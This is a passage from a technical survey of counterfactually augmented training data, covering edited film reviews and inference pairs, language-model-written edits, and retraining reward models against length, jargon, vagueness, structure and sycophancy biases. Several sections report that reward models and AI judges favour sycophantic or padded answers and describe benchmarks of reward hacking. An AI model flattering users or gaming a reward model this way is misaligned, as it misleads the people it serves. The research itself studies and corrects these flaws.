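| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

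The linear classifier trained only on the original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. It had learned to treat "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one. Because editors had left these words unchanged, the classifier trained on both original and edited reviews no longer relied on them, even though nobody had listed genre as a cue. BERT relied much less on such words to begin with, so it gained less.

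The edited test reviews came from the same workers and instructions as the training edits, so Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts are a harder test. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model twice, once on a mix of original and edited reviews and once on the same number of original reviews. The mixed data gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points. This is good evidence that the edits weakened cues nobody had targeted, at least when there were only a few thousand examples.

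On SNLI, BERT trained on 8,300 unedited pairs scored 77.8% on unedited test pairs but only 44.6% on pairs with an edited premise. Replacing most of the training pairs with edited ones lowered the first score to 73.5% and raised the second to 64.6%. Training on 500,000 unedited pairs gave only 54.3% on the edited premises. The model learned something from the edits that it did not learn from more unedited data, but these tests did not include text from other sources.

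### A causal explanation

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to explain why a classifier would rely on genre when the words of praise are right there in the text. Let a hidden common cause z affect both a core feature x₁ and a cue x₂, while only x₁ affects the label y:

x₁ = bz + u₁,  x₂ = cz + u₂,  y = ax₁ + u₃,

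where the u terms are independent noise. If a model sees x₁ exactly, least-squares regression gives x₂ a weight of zero. If it sees only a noisy version of x₁, then x₂ helps it to estimate the true value and receives some weight.

For a simple case, set a, b and c to 1, give z, u₁ and u₂ a variance of 1, and let v be the variance of the measurement noise. The weights are then

3/(3 + 2v) on the core feature and v/(3 + 2v) on the cue.

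With no measurement noise, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. With v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as v grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Text is not noisy in this sense, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network with imperfect features, learned from limited data, has a similar problem. Label-changing pairs solve it however noisy x₁ is, because they pair both values of x₁ with the same x₂.

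If the explanation is right, damaging the words that editors changed should reduce accuracy most on text from other sources. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues replaced those words in the training reviews with random ones. A linear classifier lost about 11 points of accuracy on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced the unedited words instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's Yelp accuracy fell by 31.4 points when they replaced the edited words and by 13.6 when they replaced the unedited ones, so BERT, unlike the linear classifier, did better on Yelp with the unedited words intact.

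These results suggest that editors find words that matter across domains. They don't show that editors find all such words, whereas the linear model has only one core feature, which every edit changes.

### Comparison with the same amount of plain data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing generalization test for inference. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. They then tested each model on MNLI, which covers the same task with text from ten other sources.

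Adding edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the combined set did no better than the plain set of the same size. Huang and colleagues assume that workers need about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so they see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data. The combined set likely did no better partly because edited copies repeat most of the original wording. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the plain set.

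Models trained on the two sets also performed alike on most special tests of robustness. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the right answer unchanged. On this test, the model trained with the edited examples did worse than the one trained on plain data, and worse even than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

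### Core features that nobody edits

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation that fits both the successes and the failures. For example, a premise might say that a woman is standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. An editor can make the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" contradict this premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number words occur equally often under both labels, so a model learns to ignore them.

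The process that neutralises unnoticed cues therefore also neutralises core features that the edits leave unchanged. The earlier three-cue example did not have this problem because it had only one core feature.

In the formal version, labels y are +1 or −1, core features are drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ, and spurious features are drawn from one with mean yν. The best edit moves the core features by −2yμ, which shifts their mean to that of the opposite class, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. A linear model trained on the originals and the edited copies then gives the spurious features zero weight. But if the edit moves only some of the core features, the model also gives zero weight to the core features that were not moved.

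Partial editing can therefore be worse than no augmentation. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared distance from an ideal model's predictions, on test data where the cue has become random. If every feature has unit variance and μ and ν both have length 1, the error without augmentation is 1/6. Let m be the squared length of the edited part of μ, which can be read as the share of the core signal that editors change. They conclude that augmentation increases this error whenever m is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77.

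That threshold is too high, because their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited core features, which both follow the label. When the correlation is included, the error after partial editing is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m)),

and it exceeds 1/6 when m is below one half. If editors change a quarter of the core signal, the error rises to 0.30, and if they change three quarters, it falls to about 0.07. The argument survives the correction, though with a smaller range in which edits do harm. The range also depends on how the cue behaves later. If the cue reverses instead of becoming random, the model without augmentation does much worse, and partial editing beats it once m exceeds one eighth.

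### Testing one kind of edit on another

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the crowd workers' edits into six types. They used the SNLI edits and a similar collection for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Type of edit | Example | SNLI examples | BoolQ examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adding or removing "not" | 200 | 683 |
| Quantifier | "many children" to "three children" | 344 | 414 |
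| Lexical | "swimming" to "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | "the man" to "the tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | "the lazy person" to "the person" | 562 | 44 |
| Meaning change | "saw the director" to "had just met the director" | 2,760 | 1,866 |

The experiment compared a RoBERTa model trained on 700 SNLI originals and 700 edits of a single type with a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. A test set is aligned if its edits are the same type as the training edits, and unaligned otherwise. Aligned results are in bold.

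| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Meaning change | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | **79.7%** | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | **79.3%** | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Meaning changes | 77.1% | 76.4% | **75.3%** | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on lexical edits or on insertions raised accuracy by more than 4 points on test sets with the same type of edit. But in 11 of the 15 comparisons where the test set had a different type, the model trained on edits did worse than the one trained on plain pairs. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points, though that test set has only 80 examples. Training on meaning changes transferred best, probably because replacing a whole phrase includes much of what the other types of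 edit do.

The harm is less certain than the table suggests, because it depends partly on which plain pairs were in the comparison. When Joshi and He averaged over five samples of the data, models trained on lexical edits or meaning changes beat those trained on plain data on every unaligned set. Lexical edits still helped much more on aligned examples, by almost 7 points compared with 1 to 3.4 on the unaligned sets. Insertions still lowered scores on most unaligned sets, with a 9-point drop on negation. With a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, of which only 10% were edits, no unaligned result was more than 1.5 points below that of plain data.

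Results on BoolQ are also mixed. Joshi and He kept the training set at 9,427 examples and replaced some of them with 683 edits of one type. Lexical edits raised accuracy by 11.6 points on lexical test examples and by almost 10 on quantifiers and insertions. Negation edits raised accuracy by 10.3 points on negation but lowered it by about 2 on lexical edits and meaning changes. The safest conclusion is that models learn edited features best. Whether they lose the unedited ones depends on the variety of the edits and on how much ordinary data the models are also trained on.

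When Joshi and He added more types of edit to a training set but kept its size at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose. Adding more edits from the same collection did not help in the same way, since edited SNLI data beat unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. This could explain why the film-review study, which used at most 3,400 reviews in its matched comparisons, found gains on outside text while the inference study, which used 8,300 pairs, found none, though the tasks also differ.

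Stronger models may also need the edits less. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same after training on edited data (60.2%) as after training on plain data (59.7%). RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with plain data (73.8%).

If variety is what matters, requiring editors to change as little as possible may be counterproductive. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more loosely, with the opposite verdict. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on the minimal human edits, both on film reviews and on other text.

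### Edits that strengthen other cues

Editors' habits can also become cues. In SNLI, hypotheses with "no" or "not" were already more likely to be contradictions. Joshi and He found that this imbalance was larger in the edited data, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a premise. On MNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise, accuracy was 63.3% after plain training and 55.7% after training on edits. On the test with "and false is not true", accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%, which confirms the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues.

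The edits also strengthened another known cue. Models tend to answer "entailment" when nearly all the words of a hypothesis also appear in the premise, and the share of such pairs that are entailments was higher in the edited data. On a test built to exploit this tendency, models scored below 10% with either kind of training.

Even the edited film reviews differ from ordinary text in ways that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. This isn't a problem in itself, because the edited reviews include both positive and negative ones.

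### Editors who guess the context

Label-preserving edits can also be incomplete, for a different reason. An editor must decide what the cue in a text is before writing what the text would have been if the cue had been different. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies an editor who always picks the most likely answer.

One example is a model that predicts whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends on what the review says about the product, and the cue is whether the reviewer liked it. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, one in ten is sarcastic, and half of all reviewers like the product.

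| Reviewer | Opinion | Tone of the review | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Likes it | Positive | 45% |
| Straightforward | Dislikes it | Negative | 45% |
| Sarcastic | Likes it | Neutral | 5% |
| Sarcastic | Dislikes it | Positive | 5% |

Suppose the editor receives an informative review with a positive tone. There is a 90% chance that its writer is straightforward and likes the product. The editor assumes this and writes a copy with a negative tone and the same "helpful" label. The model learns to treat positive and negative tones alike.

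In the remaining 10% of cases, the writer is sarcastic and dislikes the product. If that writer had liked it, the review would have had a neutral tone. Counterfactual invariance therefore requires the same output for all three tones, but the edited pair does not stop the model from treating neutral reviews differently.

The example works only if neutral reviews are missing from the data that the editor sees. A neutral tone can come only from a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product, so an editor who knew this would turn a neutral review into a positive one. Together with the other pair, this pair would connect all three tones. Mouli and colleagues mention that training data may lack some kinds of text, and they prove the general point with a separate linear example. Editing under the most likely context never imposes more invariance than editing under all possible contexts, and sometimes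 imposes less. They propose giving editors several plausible contexts for each text, for instance by asking them to edit the same review once as sincere and once as sarcastic.

### Edits written by language models

Automatic edits used to be poor substitutes for human ones. Kaushik and colleagues tried four programs that rewrote reviews to express the opposite sentiment. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews when trained on the programs' output, compared with 80.0% when trained on unedited data and 83.3% when trained on human edits.

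Current language models write much better edits, but they still make mistakes. For *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, a human reviewer checked 100 label-preserving edits that a language model had already approved. Of these, 98 had removed the intended cue. The original label still applied to 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 inference pairs, where small changes had made some entailments or contradictions neutral. A 10% error rate could matter, given how much a 5% rate of faulty edits damaged the bird classifier described earlier.

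Edits that change the label are harder to get right. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to edit inference pairs and short topic-labelled texts in six languages. They then trained a multilingual version of BERT with and without the edits. On English inference pairs, accuracy rose from 72.2% to between 73.5% and 74.6%, but in Swahili it fell from 59.0% to as low as 55.2%. The augmented training sets were also larger, so even the English gain may come partly from the extra data.

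Wang and colleagues found that the editing models often just added "not", as human editors had done, and that this often failed to change the label. Many edits to the topic-labelled texts changed a classifier's prediction but not the true topic, so the edited copies were mislabelled. This is a risk whenever a classifier is used to check edits, because changing a spurious cue can change the classifier's prediction without changing the core feature.

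Better edits seem to produce better training data. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a plainly prompted model lowered accuracy on two topic-classification datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a model trained specifically for the task raised accuracy on both. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) return failed edits to the language model with feedback until a classifier's prediction changes. They report that better edits bring larger gains on both original and human-edited test examples. But their method also relies on a classifier's predictions, and it succeeded far more often on film reviews (96–100%) than on inference pairs (44–83%).

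Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a current model, GPT-5-mini, to target known cues. He searched SNLI for phrases that predict a label, such as "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises so that the same hypotheses took a different label, and two language models had to approve each result. In the resulting pairs, only half of the hypotheses containing "nobody is" are contradictions.

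A small classifier originally labelled both members of a pair correctly 63.5% of the time. Training on the edited pairs and their originals raised this to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI examples kept the gain and limited the loss to one percentage point. The test pairs contained the same kinds of phrase as the training pairs and came from the same editing process, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier relied less on other cues.

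*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) suggests that such gains shrink on new edits. A contrast set consists of test examples with small edits that change the label. Across the six possible label changes in inference, training reduced the average error rate from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original contrast set, but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new one.

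Making edits less expensive doesn't answer the objection about cost, because a language model that can edit 8,000 inference pairs can write 8,000 new ones just as easily.

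## Retraining preference models against five stylistic biases

The style of a chatbot's answer can make the answer better or worse, whereas a film review's style has no bearing on whether its verdict is positive. For example, a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow, and an expert may want technical terms. So it is less obvious what an edited pair should teach a model that predicts people's preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues ran the most direct test of CDA on such models. They measured how strongly models and people favour five stylistic features, then retrained four reward models on edited answers. The models' agreement with people improved a lot for two of the features, but barely changed or got slightly worse for the other three.

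The study covers two kinds of preference model, reward models and judges. The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 comparisons. The three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are general-purpose language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained only the reward models.

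### The five biases

These examples all answer a question about the health benefits of regular exercise.

| Bias | Plain answer | Biased answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Names three benefits in 10 words | Names the same three in 41 words |
| Structure | Lists the benefits in a sentence | Lists them as 1), 2) and 3) |
| Jargon | "healthy blood pressure" | "hemodynamic homeostasis" |
| Sycophancy | Says that research shows several benefits | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" |
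| Vagueness | Exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes | Exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" |

Changing one feature at a time is hard. For example, the longer answer also adds new information by recommending 30 minutes a day, and jargon by calling stronger muscles "muscular fortification".

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how such side effects can make a reward model appear to have a bias it doesn't have. They tested whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they start with a vowel, which should make no difference. They then added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions makes the opening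 vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time. GPT-4o changed the corrected review so that it started with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing their scores gives the right answer, zero.

Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the feature, Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it, and R the reward. If the original answer has the feature, the estimated effect is

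R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and if it lacks the feature, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is correct under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their influence on the reward must not depend on the feature. The first assumption is doubtful when the feature is length, because lengthening an answer tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove some.

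To build each test pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add the bias, and rewrite it again to remove the bias. The two rewrites form the pair. In the paper's appendix, the instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy and mentions only agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the team used that instruction, the "plain" answers in the structure pairs may have kept their lists.

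The proof also covers only average differences in reward, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often one version scores higher. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 points to every answer, and each of the two rewrites being compared independently gains or loses 1 point by accident, with equal probability. The average difference is still 0.1, but the version with the feature scores higher only 75% of the time instead of always.

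### Measuring skew and miscalibration

For question i, let Δsᵢ be the score of the biased answer minus the score of the plain one. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the biased answer and 0 otherwise. Over N questions,

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0],

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ |,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Skew is how often the model prefers the biased answer. Miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority, which differs from the term's usual meaning of a mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

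The ideal skew is the rate at which people prefer the biased answer, which need not be 50%. A model can match this rate and still disagree with people on individual comparisons. If a model and a group of people each prefer the biased answer half the time, but independently of each other, the gap in skew is zero, yet they disagree on half the comparisons, so miscalibration is 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested each bias on 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

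Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the biases. The authors judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the task required expertise, but they knew what the study was about and could probably recognise the vague answers.

The human verdicts are noisy for some biases. After the team removed ties and three-way splits, 85 to 98 pairs per bias remained. The reported agreement rates imply that the three annotators were unanimous on 57% of the remaining vagueness pairs but only 16% of the remaining length pairs. Random votes would be unanimous on 14% to 25% of pairs, depending on how often annotators called a tie. Even a very good reward model would often disagree with verdicts this noisy.

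### Preferences before retraining

Before retraining, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five biases. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, and lowest for structure. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Sycophancy was a larger problem for the judges than for the reward models. The judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

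Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with preferences, using the difference in the number of tokens for length, for example. Across the five biases, the average correlation was −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences. For length alone, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67.

The biases probably come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, a structured answer was preferred to an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon was preferred to one without it 54.4% of the time. The models may have amplified such imbalances, but the team didn't test this by training models on rebalanced data. People liked jargon less in the edited pairs than in the Skywork data, perhaps because jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies real expertise.

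### Training pairs that teach dislike

To build a training pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues took a Skywork comparison in which neither answer showed the bias. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the bias, and the reward model learned to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one. Each run used 500 to 1,000 such pairs. For the structure and jargon biases, they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

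These are not minimal pairs, because the two answers already differed in quality. Suppose the chosen answer leads by d points before the edit, and the bias adds w points to the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the training loss is

−ln σ(d − w).

This loss keeps falling as w falls, even after w becomes negative. With d = 1, it is 0.47 at w = 0.5, 0.31 at w = 0 and 0.13 at w = −1. The model therefore learns to dislike the bias. A label-preserving pair, consisting of one answer with and without the bias and presented as a tie, has the loss

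−½ ln σ(w) − ½ ln σ(−w),

which is lowest at w = 0. It teaches indifference.

The team added no ordinary examples when retraining against length, vagueness and sycophancy, so the edited answer lost every comparison. The bias therefore still predicted the label, but in the opposite direction.

The training pairs may have introduced a second cue. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer, so any trace of its rewriting predicted rejection. Rewriting twice avoids this problem in the tests, but because both answers in a test pair are rewrites, the results don't show whether the models learned this cue.

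### Results for each bias

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The whole improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points across the other three biases.

The table gives changes in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them and split the change in miscalibration into two kinds of disagreement.

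| Bias | People prefer the biased answer | Skew | Miscalibration (95% interval) | Model prefers biased, people prefer plain | Model prefers plain, people prefer biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Under a third | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | −26 | +4 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | −21 | +4 |
| Length | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | −9 | +6 |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | −2 | +6 |
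| Structure | About 90% | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | −3 | +7 |

The human rates for vagueness and structure can be calculated from other figures in the paper. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. The changes in miscalibration for the other three biases could be due to chance. However, the intervals may be too wide, because they were calculated as if the scores before and after retraining came from separate samples, when both come from the same pairs.

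### Testing the overcorrection explanation

After retraining, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models preferred structured answers as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so reducing either preference moved the models away from the human rate.

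This explains the result for structure well, since people preferred the structured answer about 90% of the time and there was no excess preference to remove. But it doesn't explain the weak result for length. The retrained models still chose the longer answer about 45% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, so they had not overcorrected overall. But they began to reject some longer answers that people preferred, which cancelled most of the benefit. The last column of the table shows a similar loss for all five biases, between 4 and 7 points.

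A simpler explanation is that retraining taught a general dislike of each feature, whether or not it helped in a particular answer. Suppose the models had switched from the biased to the plain answer in a random selection of pairs. Each switch would remove a disagreement if people preferred the plain answer and create one if they preferred the biased answer. If people prefer the biased answer at rate H, then

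change in miscalibration = change in skew × (1 − 2H).

This predicts a fall of 15 points for jargon and 5 for length, no change for sycophancy, and a rise of 8 for structure. The observed changes are all within 4 points of these predictions, so they give little evidence that the models learned to tell a useful list from a needless one.

The two successes are also weaker evidence about spurious features than they seem. Most people thought that vagueness and jargon made the answers worse. A feature that makes an answer worse should affect its score, so it is closer to a core feature than to a spurious one. The edited pairs taught the models to penalize two features that people also dislike.

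### Several biases at once

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the models against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 edited pairs for each. The models' skew fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively. These gains are close to those from separate training, although the combined run used fewer pairs per bias. The researchers left out structure and sycophancy, where separate training had not helped.

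Separate training barely changed the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The combined run lowered it by about 0.9%. Edits against a few biases therefore don't seem to damage a reward model's general ability, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench a coarse measure of how useful the models are in practice.

### How far the repair reaches

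GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test edits, following the same instructions for adding each bias. The questions came from different sources, so the preference models had to apply what they learned to new topics. Apart from that, the test measured only the weakest grade of generalization, which is success on new examples of the same edit. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites may not cover all the ways these biases occur naturally.

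The team tested each retrained model only on the biases covered in its training, so the results don't show whether its response to other cues changed. Those cues are worth checking because correcting one bias may introduce another. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model that NCSOFT had built to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. They estimated that the new model improved less on length than it first appeared to, and that the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity. The retraining method also requires a list of known biases, unlike RRM, which targets cues unrelated to the question, and adversarial training, which searches for a reward model's failures.

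*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the same method more thoroughly. The researchers trained a language model to describe what a reward model likes, and used it to find six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o added these features to rejected answers, and three reward models learned to prefer the unedited chosen answers. The researchers also trained each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, a comparison missing from the earlier study.

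| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | After ordinary data | After edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

JudgeBiasBench and RewardHackBench both test whether superficial features can mislead a reward model. A separate team built JudgeBiasBench, but *RewardExplainer* and RewardHackBench share two researchers. Ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of the gain on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the edits produced most of the gain for the first two models. The strongest model, Skywork-V2, gained little from either kind of data.

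There is also some evidence that the edited data helps with faults the edits did not target. One category of RewardHackBench covers answers with broken reasoning, which was not among the six edited features. In this category, the edited data beat ordinary data by 4.3 and 5.0 points for the first two models but made no difference for Skywork-V2. Skywork-V2's score on sycophancy fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

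### The missing test on a chatbot

A chatbot trained on a reward model may produce answers unlike any in a test set, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train one on their repaired models. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot replace training a chatbot. In their construction, the reward model, the repair and the test answers stay the same, and only the chatbot's starting behaviour varies. Depending on that behaviour, training with the repaired reward can improve the chatbot, shift its reliance to another bias or make its answers worse. The test scores are the same in every case, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each answer.

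Lamparth and colleagues show what can go wrong with a simple fix, a penalty on length. They used GRPO to train a chatbot with 3 billion parameters and reduced the reward for every token in an answer. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

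Like CDA, this penalty lowers the score of a feature whether or not the feature is useful. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two different chatbots, either by training them on it or by sampling many answers and keeping the one it scores highest. They then recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, including the features the repair did not target. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating or strengthening another.

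## Neutral pairs, ties and length edits in reward-model training

Training a reward model to ignore a cue, rather than penalize it as in the five-bias study, requires different kinds of pairs. Researchers have built these pairs in four ways: borrowing answers from other prompts, editing length and content separately, editing qualities that a language model has named, and presenting equally good answers as ties. The table gives invented examples for a question about the health benefits of exercise.

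| Method | Answers in the pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed answers | One about exercise, one about bicycle repair | The answer about exercise wins |
| | One about bicycle repair, one about income tax | Tie |
| Length and content edits | A long answer cut to the length of its rival, and the rival | The rival wins, if the reward model prefers it at equal length |
| | An answer and an equally long copy with less information | The original wins |
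| Edits to named qualities | An accurate answer and a copy with a factual error | The accurate answer wins |
| | The same two answers under a question about income tax | Tie |
| Constructed ties | An answer and an equally good copy in a different style | Each wins half the time |

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences based on how well an answer serves its prompt from those based on features that do not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. To separate the two, the method shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four answers to other prompts. It labels each of the prompt's own answers, even the one that lost the original comparison, as better than any borrowed answer, and labels any two borrowed answers as a tie. Each original comparison yields eight new ones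 with a winner and six ties.

In the new comparisons, a style appears among the losers as often as among the winners. Style can still predict preference in the combined data, because the original comparisons remain in it. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that training on the combined data removes the causal link from style to preference. Suppose one in ten preferred answers starts with a stock phrase and no rejected answer does. In the original data, an answer with the phrase always beats one without it. Under the labelling rules, it would still win 56% of such comparisons in the combined data, excluding ties.

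In a similar experiment, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to about one in ten preferred answers and trained an ordinary and a robust reward model on the data. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, added the phrase to some of them at random, and selected the answer each model scored highest. The robust model's top-scoring answers contained the phrase less often. The method did not require them to specify the phrase, but the phrase was in the training data, where shuffling balanced it automatically.

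In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 comparisons and added only new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, for a total of 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. It rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions and 5 on safety, but fell by 4 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant style matters less in mathematics and code. They did not train on an equal amount of extra ordinary data, so some of the gain may come from the larger dataset.

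They also used the reward models to choose preference pairs for training chatbots by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly instead of running reinforcement learning against a reward model. When the robust model chose the pairs, the chatbot's average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5% after adjusting for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the adjustment. The main benefit was therefore much shorter answers of similar appeal.

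Almost all of the benefit came from comparing on-topic answers with borrowed ones, and the ties contributed little. Without the ties, the adjusted win rate was 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was slightly higher.

Borrowing answers from other prompts also cannot balance cues that depend on the prompt. An answer that agrees with a user's opinion of modern art is no longer sycophantic when it is paired with a question about tax, so shuffling never produces a comparison in which a sycophantic answer loses to an equally relevant one.

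### Separating length from content

Longer answers usually say more, so ordinary comparisons don't reveal the effect of length alone. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) therefore change the length of answers while keeping the meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition, and use a classifier to check that the meaning is preserved. They also change the meaning while keeping the length, for example by replacing a detail, and treat answers as equally long if they fall in the same one of five length bands.

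The researchers first use the length edits for diagnosis. When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, they cut A to the length of B and check whether the model now prefers B. They repeat this with several edits of both answers and flag the pair if the preference flips in more than half of the comparisons.

For a flagged pair, the new training data has B beating A′. It also has A beating A″, an equally long copy of A with worse content. If A and A′ are equally good, the reward model should learn the ranking

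A″ < A′ = A < B.

Kim and colleagues report that this reduced length bias in the reward model and that a chatbot trained on it gave more concise answers.

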